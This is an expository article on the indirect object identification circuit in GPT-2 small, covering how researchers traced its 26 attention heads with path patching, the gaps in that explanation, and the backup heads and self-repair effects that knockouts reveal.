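# The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small as a 2023 test of complete explanation

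## The task, the model and what a circuit explanation is

The indirect object identification circuit is a group of 26 components inside GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. These components are the main reason that GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, traced the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and tested how much of the model's behavior it explains.

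Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover the algorithms that a trained neural network runs, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Nobody writes these algorithms. They develop as training adjusts millions of numbers to improve the network's predictions, and they are spread across those numbers. By 2022 researchers had explained some parts of image-recognition networks and some very small language models. The Redwood team followed one behavior from input to output in a language model that OpenAI had built for general use, which was to their knowledge the largest attempt of its kind. During 2023 some writers cited the result as proof that people can understand language models from the inside, while others cited it to show how far off that was for a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's much larger system of that year.

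Versions of the paper differ on the size of the circuit. The abstract of the *Interpretability in the Wild* workshop paper, from the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference, gives 28 components and describes the task as one "that requires logical reasoning". The full paper, which the team posted on the preprint server arXiv late that year, gives 26 and drops the phrase about reasoning. The detailed results all concern the 26-component version. Wang and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, another machine learning conference, in Kigali in May 2023, after the program chairs had asked them to discuss the limitations more critically and tone down some overstated claims. ICLR's page for the paper still carries the old abstract with 28.

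### GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced the model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* as the smallest of four, with 12 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI later corrected the parameter count, and the model card for Hugging Face's *GPT-2* lists 124 million, but much of the interpretability literature still uses 117 million. The model was trained only to predict the next token, on about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

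For each token in the input, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers. At the start, this list encodes only the token and its position in the text. Each layer then adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts the list at the final position into logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream is a shared channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream ("reads") and adds its output back in ("writes"), so later layers can use what earlier layers wrote.

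Each layer has two parts. The first consists of 12 attention heads working in parallel, which makes 144 heads in the whole model. A head's name is its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 of layer 9. What a head does is move information from one position in the text to another, and it does so in two steps that are mathematically separate:

1. It determines where to take information from. At the current position the head computes a query, and at that position and every earlier one a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position. The weights add up to one, and a head "attends to" a token when it puts a large weight there.
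2. It determines what to carry over. The head computes a value from the stream at each position, averages the values according to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at the current position.

If x is a table with one row of 768 numbers per token, the head adds A·x·W to the stream. This formula omits a rescaling step called layer normalization. The table of weights A mixes information between positions, and it depends on the input because the queries and keys do. The matrix W is fixed after training and determines what the head extracts from a position and in what form it writes it.

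The second part of a layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that transforms the stream at each position separately. It cannot bring in information from other positions. In the example sentence, "Mary" is the second token, and the model makes its prediction at the last token, "to". Only attention heads can carry the name from one position to the other, so the Redwood team looked for their explanation among the heads.

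### The task

Indirect object identification, or IOI, means ending a two-name sentence with the name of the person who receives something, not the person who gives it. The paper calls the receiver's name, here Mary, IO, for indirect object, and the giver's name, John, S, for subject. The first occurrence of S is S1 and the second is S2. END is the last position before the prediction, here the word "to".

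Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, with slots for the names and usually for a place and an object. In most of the templates, two people go somewhere or do something together, and then one gives the other an object. In two, they have an argument instead, and the sentence ends in "said to". The team filled the slots at random from 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects. Every filler is one token long, so that positions line up from one sentence to the next. Each template also has a second version with the first two names swapped, so that always choosing the second name doesn't work. In the paper and in most of what people later wrote about it, "the IOI task" means these sentences, not English indirect objects in general.

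GPT-2 small does well on this task. The main measure is the logit difference, the score for IO minus the score for S. It averages 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and IO scores higher than S in 99.3% of them. Since logits are on a logarithmic scale, a gap of 3.56 means that the model rates Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The probability of the correct name averages 49%, and nearly all of the rest goes to words other than John. Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that the logit difference on this task ignores those other words. It measures the preference for one name over the other, given that a name is coming, but not whether the model ranks either name above "the". Explaining the logit difference therefore means explaining why the model prefers Mary to John, but not why it expects a name at all.

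A three-step procedure gets every one of these sentences right: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. According to the paper, the circuit implements this procedure. A human reader instead relies on knowing that people seldom give drinks to themselves. The two methods give the same answer on every sentence built from the templates, but they would differ if an extra sentence in the middle mentioned Mary again. The reader would still answer "Mary", whereas the procedure would have no name left to output.

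### Circuits and knockouts

The word "circuit" came to language models from work on vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that the basic units of InceptionV1, an image classifier, are features, which are directions in a layer's activity, often single neurons, that correspond to something recognizable such as a curve or a dog's head. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. The best example was curve detection. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network builds curve detectors out of simpler line detectors. They then set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it responded much like the original.

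Researchers had explained less of what happens inside language models. Elhage and colleagues analyzed toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and found pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern. After "A B ... A", these heads raise the score of B. They named the second head of the pair an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported such heads in much larger models. But its argument that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context rests on causal evidence in the small models and mainly on correlations in the large ones. When the IOI paper came out, Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". His glossary lists curve detection and induction as the other two.

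The IOI paper defines a circuit more coarsely than the vision work did. It treats the model as a graph, M, whose nodes are whole components such as attention heads and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit, C, is a part of that graph responsible for some behavior. Each head in GPT-2 small has about 200,000 parameters. One can establish that a head copies names without knowing how its parameters do this, and the paper states that its explanation does not reach the level of parameters.

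Checking a claim about C means running C without the rest of the model, and there is no clean way to do that because every component depends on a stream to which all the others contribute. The team instead ran the whole model but "knocked out" every head outside the circuit, replacing its output with something uninformative. The result is C(x), the circuit's output on input x, which they could compare with M(x), the full model's output. Their three tests of the circuit all rely on these knockouts.

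Replacing a head's output with zero works badly because the head may add roughly the same quantity to the residual stream whatever the input. Later layers were trained with that quantity present, so removing it can disrupt them in ways unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues found the results of zeroing noisy, so they used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many other sentences. The average keeps only what stays the same across sentences. If a head's output encodes that the name is Mary, the averaged output encodes something closer to the fact that there is a name.

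The effect of a knockout therefore depends on which sentences go into the average. In an early version of the work, the team averaged over IOI sentences and was puzzled to find that knocking out the heads that detect the repeated name hardly hurt performance. This happened because every IOI sentence contains a repeated name, so averaging preserved the fact of repetition. The knocked-out heads were still passing on the information that the team thought it had removed.

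The fix was a second set of sentences from the same templates but with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". The paper calls this distribution p_ABC. No name occurs twice and no single person is the obvious receiver, so the average contains no information about a repeated name, while the sentence's grammar stays the same. The team also averaged within each template, because the fifth token may be a verb in one template and a name in another, and averaging over both would lose some of the grammatical information they wanted to keep. They used the same three-name sentences to get replacement activations for path patching, the technique that they used to find the circuit.

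A knockout in this sense removes only part of what a head contributes, which limits what the explanation covers. A head outside the circuit may still supply the information that the sentence is about people and that somebody is giving something away. C(x) is computed with that information even if no head in the circuit supplies it.

The circuit also runs with all its MLPs intact, since the team never knocked them out when testing it. In separate experiments, knocking out any one MLP after the first made little difference, but knocking out the first changed the sign of the logit difference, so that the model favored John. Knocking out all the others together also changed the sign, taking the average logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. The task clearly depends on the MLPs, but the paper doesn't establish what they do for it.

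### Why this task

In a public call for more behaviors to study, Redwood Research listed what it was looking for: the behavior should occur in ordinary training text, a simple rule should describe it, and GPT-2 small, which Redwood called "frankly not that good at most things", should follow that rule at least roughly. For IOI, the rule was to fill in the name that has appeared only once. Redwood rated IOI as slightly less than ideal because no search pattern can find every instance of it in real text, as one can for acronyms, another candidate behavior in which the model completes "Big Government Agency (" with "BGA".

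The team also wanted a crisp, algorithmic behavior, because they thought a task with discrete steps was more likely to produce discrete parts in the model, and more likely to depend on one circuit than on many loose statistical associations. They wanted to study a real language model, even though its unrelated abilities would complicate the work, because they hoped to find evidence that interpreting large models "wasn't doomed". Toy models would have been easier to study but could not have supplied that evidence.

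In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models from scratch on a symbolic version of the task, which by then had become a standard benchmark, and found that one layer with two attention heads could solve it. The comparison with GPT-2 small is loose, since symbols are easier than English. Still, the difference between two heads and 26 suggests that much of the circuit's size comes from GPT-2 small and its general training, and little from the difficulty of the problem.

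The authors called this way of choosing a task "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys under the lamp because that is where the light is. They picked a behavior they already knew about and expected to be able to explain. They warned that it is probably unrepresentative, both of how hard interpretability is in general and of the behaviors people most want to understand. They suspected that most of what a language model does comes from masses of correlations spread over many components. If so, although a success on IOI is good evidence that circuit explanations exist, it is a poor guide to how often one could find them.

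Even on this narrow task, the explanation describes only average behavior. The logit difference varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of about 40%, and the team had no good explanation for this variation. They thought it likely that different templates use slightly different circuits, and that the one they found was the most active across the whole set.

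## How the researchers traced the circuit from the output back to the input

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. They first looked for the heads that write the answer at the last position, then for the heads that those depend on, and continued until they reached heads that respond to the words themselves. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that many interpretability researchers use, explains the reason for this order. Researchers already know what the output numbers mean, because each logit is the score of a particular token. The output of a head in the middle of the model is hard to interpret until they know which later part uses it.

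The same tutorial explains what one might expect to find. A head at the final "to" would have trouble counting names, because a weight of 0.3 on each of two Johns brings over the same information as a weight of 0.6 on a single John. The repetition is much easier to detect at the second "John", where a head only has to check whether the current token has occurred before. Another head can then move the result to the final "to". The model could then copy both names and delete John afterward, which would probably take an MLP, or it could stop a name-copying head from attending to John. The Redwood team found that the components that write the answer were mostly heads attending to Mary and not to John, which favors the second design.

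### Path patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different input and recomputes everything downstream. An effect on the prediction shows that the component matters, but not how. If patching head 8.6 makes "Mary" less likely, the head may have been raising the probability of "Mary" directly or through a later head. To separate these cases, the team devised path patching, which changes only what one component (the sender) passes directly to another (the receiver).

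The method needs two inputs. One is the original sentence about Mary and John. The other is one of the three-name sentences that the team also used for knockouts, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". It then takes four runs of the model, or forward passes:

1. Run the model on the three-name sentence and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence and store every head's output.
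3. Run it on the original sentence again, giving the sender its output from the three-name sentence and freezing every other head at its output from the original. The MLPs and layer norms recompute. Record what the receiver would now get as input.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, with the sender back to normal, but insert the recorded value at the receiver. Everything after the receiver recomputes as usual. Compare the logit difference with the model's ordinary one.

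Freezing the heads in the third pass isolates the route. No other head can react to the change in the sender, so the change cannot reach the receiver through a third head. It can still pass through MLPs, so "direct" in the paper means "not through another attention head". An MLP may transform the information on the way without the method revealing it.

The receiver can be the final state of the residual stream, which gives the sender's direct effect on the logits. It can also be the query, key or value input of one or more heads. The team tried each head as the sender and averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A large drop in the logit difference means that the route carries information the three-name sentence lacks, such as that John occurs twice.

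The IOI team's version of path patching searches for connections one at a time and does not test whether a finished set of connections is enough. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues at Redwood later extended the method to test this in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). In their version, a researcher names all the paths thought to matter, feeds the original input along those paths and a different input along all the others, and measures how much the output changes. The IOI team used the narrower version to find the circuit and knockouts to test it.

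### The heads that write the name

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect when the logits were the receiver. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 at the last position sharply reduced the model's preference for Mary, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it.

The three heads that favor the right answer put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. The team hypothesized that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them name mover heads. Attention alone is weak evidence for this, because a head can attend to "Mary" and copy information other than the name. So the team ran two further checks.

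Two tests checked whether the name mover heads copy the names they attend to. One compared how much a head attended to a name with how far its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit. Over 500 samples, the correlation was above 0.81. For the other, the team took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's fixed matrix W, as if the head were attending only to that name. They then converted the result into logits and checked whether the name was among the top five of the roughly 50,000 tokens. It was in more than 95% of 1,000 samples for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The paper calls this percentage the copy score. The copy score is probably the best evidence for any single claim about the circuit, since it comes from the head's own weights and covers names in general.

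Heads 10.7 and 11.10 have the same attention pattern as the name movers but write in the opposite direction, so they lower the score of the name they attend to. When the team reversed the sign of W, the two heads' copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. These negative name mover heads make the model worse at the task. With both removed, the circuit's average logit difference is 4.07, higher than the whole model's 3.56.

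It is not obvious why training would produce these negative heads. The authors speculated that the heads help the model hedge, since the training objective heavily penalizes confident mistakes. They did not test this, and researchers later studied head 10.7 in much more detail. The original paper also found that the negative heads lower the score of the correct next token when random sequences repeat, so their function is not specific to sentences about one person giving something to another.

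### The heads that steer the name movers

The name movers copy Mary because they attend to Mary, so the researchers next looked for what directs their attention. Other heads can influence the name movers through their values, keys or queries. The researchers set the values aside because the name movers evidently copy the name at whatever position they attend to. They also set the keys aside because each position in GPT-2 small receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The key at "Mary" therefore depends only on "When Mary" and cannot contain anything about who later gives the drink.

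That leaves the query, which the name movers compute at "to", when the whole sentence is available. Path patching into the name movers' queries picked out heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the team patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The team called them S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the subject, S.

The S-inhibition heads at "to" attend mostly to the second "John", with an average attention weight of 0.51. They attend very little to the first "John", even though they reduce the name movers' attention to it. The second "John" position must therefore contain information about the first.

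### Position and token signals

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on two kinds of information. A token signal would identify a particular name, such as "John", and keep the name movers from attending to it wherever it occurs. A position signal would identify a place, such as "the second of the two names", and keep them from attending to whatever name is there. Both signals point to the same word in any one sentence, so the team built sentences to separate their effects.

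The researchers ran the model on an altered sentence, took the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads, and inserted them into a run on the original sentence. For example, the altered sentence might swap the first two names to give "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The token signal is still "avoid John", but the position signal is now "avoid the first name". The first name in the original sentence is Mary, so the two signals conflict.

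By varying names and order, the team obtained six combinations. It described the results with a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

The position value is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one. The token value is 1 for the original signal, −1 when the signal is for Mary instead of John, and 0 when it is for a name that is not in the sentence. The sentences below illustrate the six cases, and the measured values are averages over the whole dataset.

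| Sentence supplying the S-inhibition output | Position | Token | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave | 1 | 1 | 3.30 | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Tom …, Tom gave | 1 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | 1 | −1 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | −1 | 1 | −1.32 | −0.99 |
| When Tom and Alice …, Tom gave | −1 | 0 | −2.31 | −1.96 |
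| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | −1 | −1 | −3.30 | −3.16 |

The fourth row shows the conflict just described, with the token signal pushing toward Mary by 0.99 and the position signal pushing toward John by 2.31. The position signal is stronger, so the model's output favors John. Inverting both signals makes the output favor John almost as strongly as it originally favored Mary, even though the input text has not changed.

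The paper reports that the formula's mean error is 7% of the baseline. The rounded figures above give about 0.28 logits, or nearly 8%. The errors are systematic, since all six measured values are higher than the formula predicts. Adding a constant of 0.28 would cut the average error to about 0.1, which suggests a small, steady preference for the correct name that does not depend on either signal. Still, two numbers account for nearly all of a range of 6.7 logits, which is a good result for an explanation of a language model's internals.

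### The heads that detect the repeated name

The team applied path patching to the inputs of the S-inhibition heads to find out where these heads get their information. Of these inputs, the values mattered most, and four heads at the second "John" had a significant effect through the values.

Attention heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. The team called them duplicate token heads. To test them outside the task, the team generated sequences of 100 random tokens and repeated each sequence, so that every token in the second half had an exact earlier copy. Both were among the three heads in the model that attended most strongly to the earlier copy.

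The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to the token after the first "John", here "went", as induction heads do. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a minimal account of the mechanism. In this sentence, a head in an earlier layer attends from "went" to the previous token and records at "went" that this token was "John". The induction head's query at the second "John" matches positions that follow a "John", so it attends to "went". Ordinarily it would then raise the score of "went".

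If 5.5 and 6.9 were induction heads, some other head had to be writing that record of the preceding token at "went". The team patched into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at that position to look for it and found 2.2 and 4.11, which it called previous token heads. On the random sequences, these two attended more to the preceding token than any other head did. On the same sequences, 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the strongest induction pattern and among the twenty that contributed most to predicting the next token.

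The name "induction head" may make these heads seem better understood than they are. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the minimal account in a two-layer model without MLPs, it explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's predictions. Allowing for more information from first-layer heads at the relevant positions raised that to 48.6%.

GPT-2 small has other induction heads, such as 5.1, but the circuit uses 5.5. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues offer an explanation in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They found that 5.1 responds mainly when at least two tokens in a row repeat, whereas 5.5 needs only one. In the example, only "John" repeats. The token before it is "and" the first time and a comma the second, so 5.1 has little to match.

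Duplicate token heads and induction heads attend to different words, but where they attend depends on where the first "John" is, so the team suspected that both supply the position signal. When it patched in their outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when it patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect, so these heads supply the position signal but hardly any of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads could get the token signal from the second "John", which they attend to.

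### What "position" turned out to mean

The researchers did not know what the position signal consisted of, but they expected it to be mainly the distance between the two Johns. As evidence, they found that putting extra words at the start of the sentence barely changed the logit difference, which was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 after. This rules out absolute position. But adding words at the start changes neither the distance between the names nor their order, so the result is consistent with either.

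Kissane and colleagues answered the question two years later. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In layer 5 they found three features whose removal noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three were active on repeated tokens, but they differed in whether the earlier copy came before or after the word "and".

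They then tested this without the autoencoders. At the second "John", they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with outputs from a different sentence. That sentence had other names and extra words, both at the start and between the two mentions of the subject, but the same order around "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing those outputs counts as 0%. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. The signal therefore depends heavily on one conjunction, which all of the templates happen to contain, and is neither a distance nor simply "the second name in the sentence".

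The induction heads offer a plausible explanation. They attend to whatever follows the first "John", which is "went" if John is the second name and "and" if he is the first. A head trained to predict the next word would then indicate the order of the names as a by-product. Some support comes from *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), by Ge, Zhu and colleagues. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", they found that the second "John" activates an induction feature that raises the score of "and". A later feature at "to" then picks out a person mentioned after an "and", and the name movers copy Mary.

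Picking the person after "and" would give the wrong answer if the first two names were swapped, because that person would now be John. Ge and colleagues found that the same heads were active in the swapped version, but with completely different features inside them. "Mary" activated a feature for the likely main topic of a text, and the repeated "John" suppressed the search for the person after "and". They examined only one pair of sentences closely and call their interpretation non-rigorous. But if it holds more generally, what looks like one circuit at the level of heads is two mechanisms at the level of features, and averaging over both name orders hides the difference.

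The signal reaches the name movers in a simpler way. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) broke each S-inhibition head's weight matrix into 64 components, each of which can write along only one direction in the residual stream. In most of these heads, one or two components accounted for most of the connection to name mover 9.9. They then replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along one such direction. Depending on how they scaled the vector, 9.9's attention moved away from either the first or the second name, regardless of which name was correct. Nothing in the inserted vector came from the sentence, so the direction must encode something like "not the first" or "not the second".

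Merullo and colleagues also found that the S-inhibition heads are active in ordinary web text, especially in lists, where they attend from a comma back to items already mentioned. This fits a general role in avoiding repetition better than a role specific to indirect objects.

### The complete circuit

The team found three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, by patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys instead of their values. Head 0.10 attends to the first "John" but also to words in between. Head 5.8 favors the token after the first "John", but with a weight below 0.1, and 5.9 also attends to tokens before the name. The team called them "fuzzy" duplicate token and induction heads and supposed that they amplify the position signal. Head 0.10 did not stand out on the random tokens, although in ordinary text it does attend from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence.

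| Class | Heads | Number | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 3 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 4 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 3 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 2 | "to" | "Mary" |
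| Backup name mover | in layers 9 to 11 | 8 | "to" | varies |

The eight backup name movers take over the copying when the ordinary name movers are missing. They bring the circuit's total to 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 8 = 26 attention heads.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%, but the paper's introduction gives its size as 1.1%. The smaller figure is a share of the pairs of a head and a token position. Each head belongs to the circuit at only one position, so head 9.9 counts at "to" but not at "store". The example sentence has 14 tokens, which makes 144 × 14 = 2,016 pairs, and 26 of those is 1.3%. Most of the other sentences are longer. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, report a range of 14 to 20 tokens for the same templates. A 16-token sentence has 2,304 pairs, which brings the share to 1.1%. Both percentages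 are correct, but 1.1% makes the circuit sound much more compact than it is when measured in heads. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in each layer.

The researchers match the main classes of heads to the three steps for solving the task. The duplicate token heads, supported by the induction and previous token heads, correspond to finding the names. The S-inhibition heads correspond to discarding the repeated name, and the name movers to outputting the remaining one.

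The circuit matches the last two steps of the algorithm well and the first less closely. The duplicate token heads find repeated tokens of any kind, as the random sequences showed, and no part of the circuit specifically finds names. Yet the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "store", which also occurs only once. The information that "Mary" is a name presumably reaches them through their keys, which the team chose not to trace.

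Franco and Crovella traced attention back through the model by taking a head that attends strongly to some token, finding the few components of its query and key weights that produce this attention, and identifying which earlier heads wrote into those components. Their method does not compare the sentence with an altered one. Starting from the three name movers, they found that the model adds the relevant features to the correct name's position very early. For head 9.9, the strength of these features cleanly separated names from other words.

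Their trace also serves as an independent check on the original circuit, and it broadly matched the connections and the tokens that carry them. When they kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads in their graph were in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, and their graph contained 69% of that circuit's heads. The methods measure different things, so one would not expect a perfect match. But the overlap suggests that the main structure is real and that the exact list of 26 heads depends partly on the method used.

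### What the trace left unexplained

The researchers omitted some checks "due to time constraints". They did not use the weights to test whether the queries and keys of the duplicate token heads match when two tokens are the same, or whether these heads copy information about position. They also omitted a similar analysis of how the weights of the induction heads produce matching and copying, and did not investigate how the output of an induction head, which normally helps predict the next word, comes to work as a position signal. The evidence for these two classes of heads consists of attention patterns and the effects of patching. The evidence for the name movers is stronger because it includes a test of what their weights do.

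Layer norms are another gap, since they rescale the residual stream before each head or MLP reads it, by an amount that depends on everything in the stream at that position. When the researchers measured how strongly the name movers write a name, they left out the final rescaling because the approximations they tried were complicated and gave similar results.

The search covered only attention heads, which leaves a large gap because the model fails at the task without its MLPs. Even the copy score depends on the first MLP, since the team had to use the residual stream after that layer. The first MLP may turn raw tokens into a form that later heads can use, which would explain this dependence, but the paper doesn't establish that. Arthur Conmy, a co-author, noted in Nanda's walkthrough that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, does IOI by composing MLPs. In that model, a search limited to attention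 heads would have missed much of the mechanism.

The most central gap in the explanation concerns the S-inhibition heads. Every later step depends on these heads attending to the second "John", but the researchers say they do not understand the heads' attention patterns. The heads give that token a weight of 0.51, so nearly half of their attention goes to other tokens. Patching showed that their queries had no significant direct input from other heads, and the three fuzzy heads that act on their keys contribute only modestly. Franco and Crovella found another candidate, head 2.8, outside the circuit's 26 heads. It attends to the verb "gave" and feeds into both head 8.6 and the previous token head 4.11. If that connection matters, the S-inhibition heads are directed partly by information about the act of giving, which the three-step procedure does not use.

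## The backup heads that appear when other heads are removed

Each main class in the circuit contains several heads that do much the same job, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any copies. They knocked out all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), the heads that write the answer, at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, much less than expected.

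The team then repeated the path patching experiment on the model after the knockout to find which heads were now writing the name. Several heads that had made small positive contributions before the knockout were now the main contributors. The negative name movers had weakened, and one of them, 10.7, now favored the correct name. With these changes, the model produced almost the same result as before.

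### Eight heads and an arbitrary cutoff

The team called the new contributors backup name mover heads. To qualify, a head had to raise the logit difference by more than 2% after the knockout and belong to no other class. The authors say that they chose the cutoff arbitrarily and that the exact choice of backups makes little difference to the circuit's behavior. Still, a different cutoff could have changed the circuit's total of 26 heads.

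Eight heads qualified. When the team examined how they behave in the undamaged model, only half of them resembled name movers.

| Heads | Attend mainly to | Effect on the names |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | "Mary" | Raise Mary, as name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" equally | Raise both |
| 11.2 | First "John" | Raises John more |
| 9.7 | Second "John" | Raises or lowers John, depending on which part of the paper one reads |

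Two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot be backups in the ordinary sense, because their output is the same before and after the knockout. All the heads in a layer run in parallel, so knocking out 9.6 and 9.9 cannot change the output of another head in layer 9, and neither can knocking out 10.0, which is in a later layer. Later MLPs and the final rescaling may process the output of 9.0 and 9.7 differently after the knockout, which can change their measured effect on the answer. They qualified because the rule was based on the size of a head's effect after the knockout and not on how much the effect had grown.

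The paper gives conflicting descriptions of head 9.7. The main text describes it as copying the second "John", while the appendix describes it as writing negatively, which would lower John's score. The appendix is probably right, because the team selected heads that helped the correct answer, and 9.7's output was the same before and after the knockout.

### Why a knockout can mislead

A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the answer, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the score changes when a researcher removes the head and lets the rest of the model respond. For the name movers, the total effect was much smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a head also deprives later heads of its output.

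McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe two simple ways this can happen. Suppose one part of a model contributes x to the output and a later part contributes f, so the output is x + f.

- In erasure, the later part contributes −x. The output is zero with the earlier part in place, and still zero without it.
- In self-repair, the later part contributes nothing while the earlier part is working, but contributes the missing x when the earlier part is gone. The output is x in both cases.

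Removing an earlier part of a model changes nothing if a later part was already erasing its effect, because the earlier part had no net influence. Removal also changes nothing under self-repair, where the earlier part was producing the whole answer and a later part takes over. A knockout gives the same result in both cases as it does for a part that does nothing at all. The IOI circuit seems to contain both patterns, since its negative heads resemble erasure and its backup heads resemble self-repair. Most of the literature uses "self-repair" for both.

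Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the idea into a measurement:

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the removed head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This amount is the self-repair, calculated as −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

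Removing a head to measure its effect changes the circuit being measured, which is a problem for any account that claims to be complete. An account of the undamaged model could leave out most of the backups without losing much, but one that must also predict what happens under knockouts, as the completeness test requires, has to include them. Researchers who look for circuits by removing one head at a time may also underrate the name movers, because the backups compensate for their loss, and miss the backups, because they do little while the name movers are working.

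Rushing and Nanda think the damage to circuit research is limited. A researcher who only needs to know whether a head belongs in a circuit can tolerate some error in its measured importance, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest. Partial repair mostly affects borderline cases. However, they warn that repair can be nearly total on narrow sets of prompts, and a 5% loss after removing all three name movers is close to total repair.

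### Whether dropout was the cause

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that a network does not depend on any one of them. A model trained this way might well learn to keep working when some of its parts are removed. The researchers did not test this idea and called for more work on where the effect comes from.

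McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind soon found similar behavior in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they removed one whole attention or MLP layer by replacing its output with what it produced on other prompts, then measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed.

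In one case, the researchers removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top choice, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The researchers named the growth of the other attention layers' contributions the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

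Their result shows that a model can develop self-repair without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They write that this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout may still have played a part in GPT-2 small, a different model in which the repair happens between individual heads. A clean test would compare two copies of GPT-2 small, one trained with dropout and one without.

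If dropout is not the cause, it is unclear why training produces backups, since nobody removes layers from a model in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would reward robustness much as dropout does. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is conjecture.

### The negative heads and copy suppression

The best-explained part of the repair comes from the negative name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that the head's main function is to suppress words that the model is about to repeat, whether or not the text involves indirect objects.

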